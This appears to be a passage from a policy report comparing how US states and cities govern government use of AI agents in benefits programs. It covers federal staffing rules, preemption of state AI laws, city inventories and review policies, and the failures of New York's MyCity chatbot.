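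Congress wrote the merit-staffing rule to prevent patronage, long before AI agents existed. But an agent isn't a merit employee, so a state can't let it make the final decision. The Department of Agriculture's January 2024 guidance on automation in SNAP could not change that, because guidance can't override a statute.

The rule protects the decision much better than the work that leads up to it. Indiana learned this after it hired IBM in 2006 to modernize its welfare system. Contractors took over much of the intake and paperwork, while state employees kept the final say on eligibility. Documents went missing, and the state denied people benefits for "failure to cooperate". Virginia Eubanks reported in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that Indiana denied more than a million applications in three years, 54 percent more than in the three years before. The state canceled the contract in 2009. An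 agent that lost the cook's pay stub could cause the same kind of denial, even if a merit employee had to approve it.

Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, has a similar staffing rule but allows more automation. A state may delegate eligibility decisions only to a government agency with merit staff. But the state must try to renew people's coverage using data it already has before asking them for anything, and many states do this by computer. The state must ask a person for more information before ending their coverage because of what a database shows.

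This is a good model for agents because software can approve a person by itself but must give them a chance to respond before refusing them. It would not have saved the cook's grant in the spring review, because the agent's request went to her old address.

Federal oversight can also correct an error that no single appeal would reveal. In 2023, Medicaid officials found that about 30 states were renewing coverage by household instead of by person. If a parent no longer qualified, the system could drop a child who still did. The federal government made the states pause those terminations and restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people. An AI agent that misread vacation payouts in 20 states would call for the same response.

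The heating program has weaker protection. The SNAP and Medicaid staffing rules don't apply to it. States have wide discretion over federal heating money, and in many states, nonprofit organizations take the applications.

Financial pressure may push states to automate faster than these rules slow them down. Under a 2025 federal law, states with high SNAP payment error rates will have to pay up to 15 percent of benefit costs from October 2027. The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful denials, which officials measure separately. A state could therefore lower its rate by using an agent that denies every doubtful application. If the federal government wants accurate agents, it should include wrongful denials in the rate.

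Medicaid changes will add to the pressure. The same law requires many states to start checking by January 2027 that certain adults are working, studying or volunteering. It also requires more frequent eligibility checks for many of the same people. Agents could help by finding proof in existing records, but their mistakes could cause people to lose their health coverage. States usually need federal approval to get federal money for large Medicaid and SNAP computer projects, so federal officials could require tests of such agents before paying.

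### Federal limits on state AI laws

On the day OMB issued its memo on language models, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that have them. It also called for a federal law that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws.

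The order told officials not to propose preempting state laws on government procurement and use of AI. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 kept that exception. Laws like Kentucky's and Maryland's, which cover only government, should therefore be fairly safe from preemption by a bill that follows the framework. Texas's HB 149 is more exposed because it also regulates private companies.

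The executive order's exception for a state's own use of AI applies only to the proposed legislation, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions. It also doesn't bind Congress. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no general exception for a state's own use. The ban mentioned procurement only to protect state rules that made AI easier to adopt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

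States would have a second defense under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the US Supreme Court held that a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private actors, and that Congress can't dictate what laws states pass. A federal law that stopped Montana from requiring its own caseworkers to review an AI agent's decisions would be hard to justify under that ruling. Congress could still attach conditions to federal money, within limits.

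Purchasing conditions are less secure because they affect private companies. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that refused contracts to companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. The Court treated the law as an attempt to regulate the companies, not as an ordinary choice about what to buy. A state that requires a heating agent to read pay stubs accurately is choosing a product, but if a state refused to buy from any company whose other products broke its AI standard, a court might treat that as regulation.

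The federal government can also use purchasing to find out how state laws affect AI models. Under OMB's memo on language models, agencies may ask vendors to disclose changes made to comply with any other government's regulations. The memo doesn't forbid such changes, but a company that wants federal contracts might hesitate to sell everyone a single model built to satisfy a state's rules.

Even if a future federal preemption law includes an exception for state agencies, the wording of that exception will matter. An exception for only "procurement" could leave out AI agents that employees build themselves, and one for only "states" could leave cities unsure whether their own rules still apply.

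## How do city rules compare?

Some cities wrote rules for their own use of AI before most states did, and a few publish more about it. San José reviews AI tools before buying them. New York City lists the tools its agencies use, San Francisco is still compiling such a list, and Boston has built software that lets AI agents read its public data. Only New York records how far each tool can act on its own, which is the closest any of the four comes to a rule for agents.

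### San José's review

The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) took effect two years before Oregon's. It applies to anyone who buys, configures, develops or uses AI for the city, including contractors and volunteers. They must put the system through an AI Review, which the city's digital privacy officer coordinates. The policy doesn't mention AI agents, but its definition of a system covers any software that uses AI to produce decisions.

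San José ties its review to purchasing. According to the city's account on NIST's website, every technology purchase gets a procurement review and every proposal gets an initial risk analysis, but only medium- and high-risk proposals need an impact assessment. The city then sets terms for using the system, lists it in a public register if it affects residents, and keeps monitoring it if it is high-risk.

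The City of San José's AI handbook gives purchasing officers a checklist for recognizing AI. A product may count as AI if it uses data to make predictions or decisions, if it augments or replaces human decision-making, or if the company's marketing uses words like "personalized" and "adaptive". This is cruder than Oregon's definition but would probably catch more products. For example, San José would at least look at a fixed formula that refuses everyone over an income limit, because it replaces a caseworker's decision, while Oregon's policy excludes it.

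Vendors give the technical details of their product in an AI FactSheet. On the City of San José's template, they explain how the system handles outliers, what conditions it works best in, and how the buyer can monitor its performance. The outlier question is the relevant one for the cook's heating application, because her vacation payout was an outlier. A vendor could still answer it vaguely, so a heating program would also need to run its own test.

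San José also bans fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights or safety unless they have "meaningful human oversight". Like Oregon's "appropriate", "meaningful" does not specify how much oversight is enough.

The city has stricter rules for reporting harm. Employees who learn that an AI system has caused harm must report it within 24 hours to their supervisor, the privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations. If a caseworker found the misread pay stub, the privacy officer would hear about it by the next day and could look for the other 29 families. But the policy doesn't require anyone to tell those families. A caseworker might also hesitate to report to an employee relations office if she thinks she will be blamed.

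The policy's shutdown rule also has a weakness. The city must stop using a system that no longer provides "a positive outcome to the City", unless the CIO makes an exception. The city could judge an agent's outcome positive because it saved 167 hours, even if it wrongly refused 30 families.

Many San José employees now build their own AI tools. The city has trained more than 1,000 employees since 2024, Fox-Sowell reports. *San José to Release RFP for Generative AI Platform* (2025) gives the size of the city's workforce as 7,000. One of the employees' tools reviews contractors' submissions, identifies missing information and drafts a reply. If an employee let it send the replies too, it would do the same job as the agent that asked the cook for another pay stub. San José's policy covers people who develop or configure AI, so the employee would still need a review even though the city hadn't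 bought anything.

### New York City's list of tools

New York City's Local Law 35 requires agencies to report every year on tools that use AI or similar methods, help make decisions, and materially affect the public. The Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) notes that the first count, in 2022, was 31 tools at 11 agencies, and that few other cities publish anything similar.

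The latest report added a question about autonomy, with four possible answers. An "informative" tool gives employees output that they can ignore. A "supervised" tool acts only with an employee's permission, while a "monitored" one acts unless an employee overrides it. A "fully autonomous" tool acts with no employee involved. The city's examples of full autonomy include a chatbot that receives documents and decides permit applications, which would be an agent under most definitions.

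California's and Oregon's inventories have no such column, so this is progress. But the label describes how much control a tool has over the way its output is used, which may differ from its effect on people. The city's child welfare agency has 100 housing vouchers for families in its prevention services. Every month a model ranks those families by their risk of applying for a homeless shelter, and the agency uses the ranking as one way to find families to help. The report accurately labels the model "informative", since employees can ignore the list, but a family near the bottom may never get a visit about a voucher. The same problem arose when a tool moved the cook's heating application to the back of the queue.

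Giving each tool a single label also works poorly for agents, because one agent may need approval for some actions but not others. An agency could label a heating assistance agent "supervised" because it needs approval to deny applications, even if it can close a file on its own when the applicant doesn't reply.

The list depends on agencies to report their own tools. Thirty-nine of the 58 agencies that took part reported none, including the Department of Finance and the Housing Authority. That may be correct under the three-part test, but agencies evidently don't all interpret the test the same way. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) notes that at least one agency and four mayoral offices reported using ChatGPT for tasks like drafting emails, which seem unlikely to pass the test.

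The state comptroller's follow-up audit in August 2026 reached a similar conclusion. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city still had no complete inventory of AI tools and no formal process for public complaints, and it assessed the tools' risks on a "consultative or voluntary basis". An agency could therefore start using an AI agent without outside approval.

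The city council had already voted 48 to 0 in November 2025 to fix this by creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. Under *NYC Council Introduction 199* (New York City Council, 2024), the office will assess the risks of tools before agencies launch them, take complaints about specific tools, and carry out corrective action. One companion bill requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed (New York City Council, 2025), and another requires standards that every agency must follow. Few states have laws as strong as these, at least on paper.

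The office was due by June 2026. New York City budgeted $1.4 million for six employees, but by the end of August it had announced nothing more about the office's work. According to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025), the package was at least the council's third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own algorithms.

### The MyCity chatbot

New York also has the best-documented failure. In the fall of 2023, the city launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about its rules. When reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it the next year, it answered that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and it could not give the correct minimum wage.

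The chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an agent. But Virginia's regulatory office worried about this kind of error when it considered a chatbot for business permits.

The reporters found these errors by asking ordinary questions. Testing with 50 questions with known answers, starting with the minimum wage, would probably have exposed them before launch. The Markup (2024) quoted Rakesh Malhotra, a contractor on the project, as saying the team worked through concerns "but not as a means to slow things down".

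The city kept the chatbot online, and Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it. Officials improved some answers, seemingly restricted which questions it would answer, and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal advice. The warning leaves users to check the answers themselves, even though they came to the city because they didn't know the rules.

The chatbot stayed up for nearly two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it as a possible budget saving. By February 4 the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Building the chatbot's foundations reportedly cost almost $600,000. The larger MyCity project, meant to put city services in one place, cost $100 million. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded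 that the city had managed the project poorly.

Reporters found the problem, and it ended as a result of an election. Local Law 35 required agencies to describe their tools but didn't make anyone responsible for shutting down a bad one.

Maricopa County, Arizona, did more testing before it launched a similar assistant, Mari, in June 2026. *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the county tried 11,000 prompts first, nearly as many as the 12,000 questions the public asked in the weeks after launch. The article gives no error rate, so it's hard to say how well Mari did. The county also keeps conversations for about 13 months. A heating program with similar records could search them for people its chatbot had wrongly discouraged from applying, such as the cook.

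### San Francisco's unfinished inventory

San Francisco's AI inventory began when Supervisor Hilary Ronen asked which AI programs the city used and found that no one person or department knew, according to Government Technology's *S.F. Bill Calls for Inventory of AI Tools City Uses*. The Board of Supervisors then passed an ordinance adding Chapter 22J to the city's code, which provides for a public inventory, reporting duties and enforcement measures.

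San Francisco requires departments and vendors to answer 22 standard questions about each AI technology in use. The city promised a complete list by January 2026 in its description of the *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*, but on February 1 it still called the list "preliminary".

The inventory leaves out AI that departments use only for internal administration or cybersecurity. This keeps it short, but many agents will start in internal administration, where NASCIO expects states to try them first. An agent that sorts a benefits office's email could stay off the list for a year. If it then got permission to close cases, the department would have to notice that the exclusion no longer applied.

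San Francisco has also used AI on its own rules, as Virginia did. The city and a Stanford lab used an AI tool to search nearly 16 million words of codes and resolutions for every report the law requires. City lawyers then asked departments which reports they still needed. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* describes a proposal to delete or merge 174 of the required reports.

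This task was safer than Virginia's because an employee can check whether a section requires a report by reading it, and any requirement the tool missed stayed in the code. People made the riskier choice of which reports to drop. Mission Local (2026) reported that the supervisors passed the 362-page ordinance 7 to 4 in July 2026, over objections that it was too broad for a single vote and changed important reporting duties, including some on surveillance. A bill that long could remove a duty to disclose AI with little debate.

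### Boston's read-only agents

Boston has done the most with agents. It launched a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. StateScoop reported that residents can have an AI model analyze the city's open data without knowing how to use a database, and that the city's CIO, Santiago Garces, hopes other cities will adapt the tools.

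Garces started with open data because it is already public, according to PYMNTS's *Boston Tests If AI Agents Can Unlock City Data*. The listing for MCP Market's *Boston Core* describes the agents' access as read-only. Under this simple form of least privilege, an agent can give a resident a wrong answer, but it can't change a record or reveal a private one. A state could copy this design with little risk, but it would learn little about running an agent that handles benefits.

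Boston's written policy covers generative AI, and the city doesn't appear to have published separate approval rules or penalties for agents. Its evidence of success is also thin. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Agentic AI Comes to City Hall* credits the city with tripling user satisfaction through an AI-powered web search. That doesn't show the search is accurate, because users can be satisfied with a wrong answer that sounds confident, as a shop owner misinformed by MyCity may have been.

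Boston has also drawn attention to the use of agents by people outside government, which most state rules don't cover. The Burnes Center at Northeastern University warns that these agents could reserve scarce public services, submit fraudulent requests or overwhelm government websites. Suppose a heating program has money for 2,000 grants and awards them in order of application. If families with agents apply within a second of the program opening, applications sent by mail could arrive too late, even though nobody broke a rule and no agent made a mistake. The program could avoid this by taking applications for two weeks and then ranking them by need.

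The table compares the four cities.

| City | Are agents named? | Who approves a use? | What is public? | What happens on a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San José | No | Privacy officer coordinates a review | Register of approved AI that affects residents | Discipline up to dismissal; a vendor may be in breach of contract |
| New York City | No, but each tool has an autonomy level | No citywide approval yet; a new office should assess tools before launch | Annual report and data set | New office can take corrective action once it exists |
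| San Francisco | Not in the inventory's summary | The inventory ordinance concerns reporting, not approval | Preliminary inventory | Ordinance includes enforcement measures |
| Boston | In its projects, not its generative AI policy | None reported | Open data that agents can read | None reported |

### The District of Columbia's training rule

The District of Columbia is a city that also performs state functions, such as running its own Medicaid and food assistance programs. In February 2026 it became the first major US city to require AI training for all employees and contractors. They have 90 days from notification to complete a free online course, according to the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *DC Becomes First Major U.S. City to Require Responsible AI Training* (2026). A 2024 mayor's order also requires agencies to show how any AI tool they want to use fits six values,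 including accountability and a clear benefit to residents.

Including contractors is sensible, because they often do the same work as employees. But the course is about generative AI, and the announcement describes it as clarifying when human review is "beneficial", not when the District requires it. Training probably helps most with mistakes people make through ignorance, such as pasting tax records into a public chatbot. It helps less when a reviewer has only a minute per file. In the mammogram study, even the most experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions despite years of training.

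### Cities and states on the three tests

San José's ban on fully automated decisions is about as strong as Oregon's. Montana goes further by requiring a person to review recommendations as well as decisions. New York City's autonomy levels would show an outsider where human review is missing, but they don't require that review.

Testing is the weakest part of the cities' rules. San José asks vendors how to monitor performance, but its policy sets no minimum standard. New York City's technology office hadn't finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias when the state audited it. Texas has a better rule than any of the four cities because it requires agencies to document performance before launch and after every material change.

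San José does best on accountability. It names the officer who receives reports of harm, sets a deadline, and specifies penalties for employees and vendors. The Utah, Oregon and Virginia rules described earlier include no penalties. Kentucky's rules would still help the cook more, because she could learn how the agency used AI and appeal.

### Is it easier for cities?

Having fewer systems is a fairly good explanation for San José's head start, because it lets a city write rules faster and publish more. It doesn't explain New York City's, which has more employees than most state governments and reported nearly as many tools as the 90 or so uses that Virginia's IT agency had approved. San Francisco is much smaller than New York, but nobody there could say what AI the city used.

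The number of tools a government lists seems to depend more on its legal definition than on its size, so a state could lengthen its list by rewording the definition. New York City listed 86 tools, while the whole state of California listed six high-risk systems in use. California's law covers only scores and similar outputs behind decisions with a significant effect, while New York City's covers tools that assist decisions affecting the public's "interests".

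Cities aren't reliably faster than states either. San José was two years ahead of Oregon, but New York's new office and San Francisco's full inventory missed their deadlines.

Cities are often said to have less staff and less bargaining power than states, and a company may ignore a questionnaire from one mid-sized city. San José ran into this problem and responded by organizing other governments. The GovAI Coalition began in 2023, while the city was asking companies for more information about their products, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. By March 2024 it had more than 150 local, county and state agencies and had published a shared fact sheet and standard contract clauses, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) article co-written by a San José employee. A vendor can fill in the same fact sheet for every member, so it has less reason to refuse.

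Bargaining power doesn't guarantee good results, though. New York City spent $100 million on MyCity, far more than most states could spend on a single website, and its chatbot still gave the wrong minimum wage.

### What states have borrowed

There is little evidence that states have copied these practices. State agencies belong to the GovAI Coalition, which shows interest but doesn't show that they use its clauses in their contracts. San José described its work as something state agencies could replicate, and Kim and Kesari recommended its approach to risk, but neither proves that a state has adopted it.

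Similarities between state and city policies don't always mean that one copied the other. Virginia's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has almost the same name as one of the GovAI Coalition's templates, but Canada's government was using that name by 2019. New York State opened AI training to its entire workforce two months after the District's announcement, but it had already run a pilot in eight agencies, so it probably didn't get the idea from the District.

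Cities have borrowed from federal and international bodies. San José defines AI in nearly the same words as a 2020 federal law, and New York City's autonomy scale cites the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. San José also measured its program against NIST's risk framework, which most state AI officers use. City and state rules may look alike because they have the same sources.

States could still borrow much from cities with little effort. Those without standard contract terms for AI could start from the coalition's clauses. States could also add New York City's autonomy question to their inventory forms and ask it separately about each action an agent can take.
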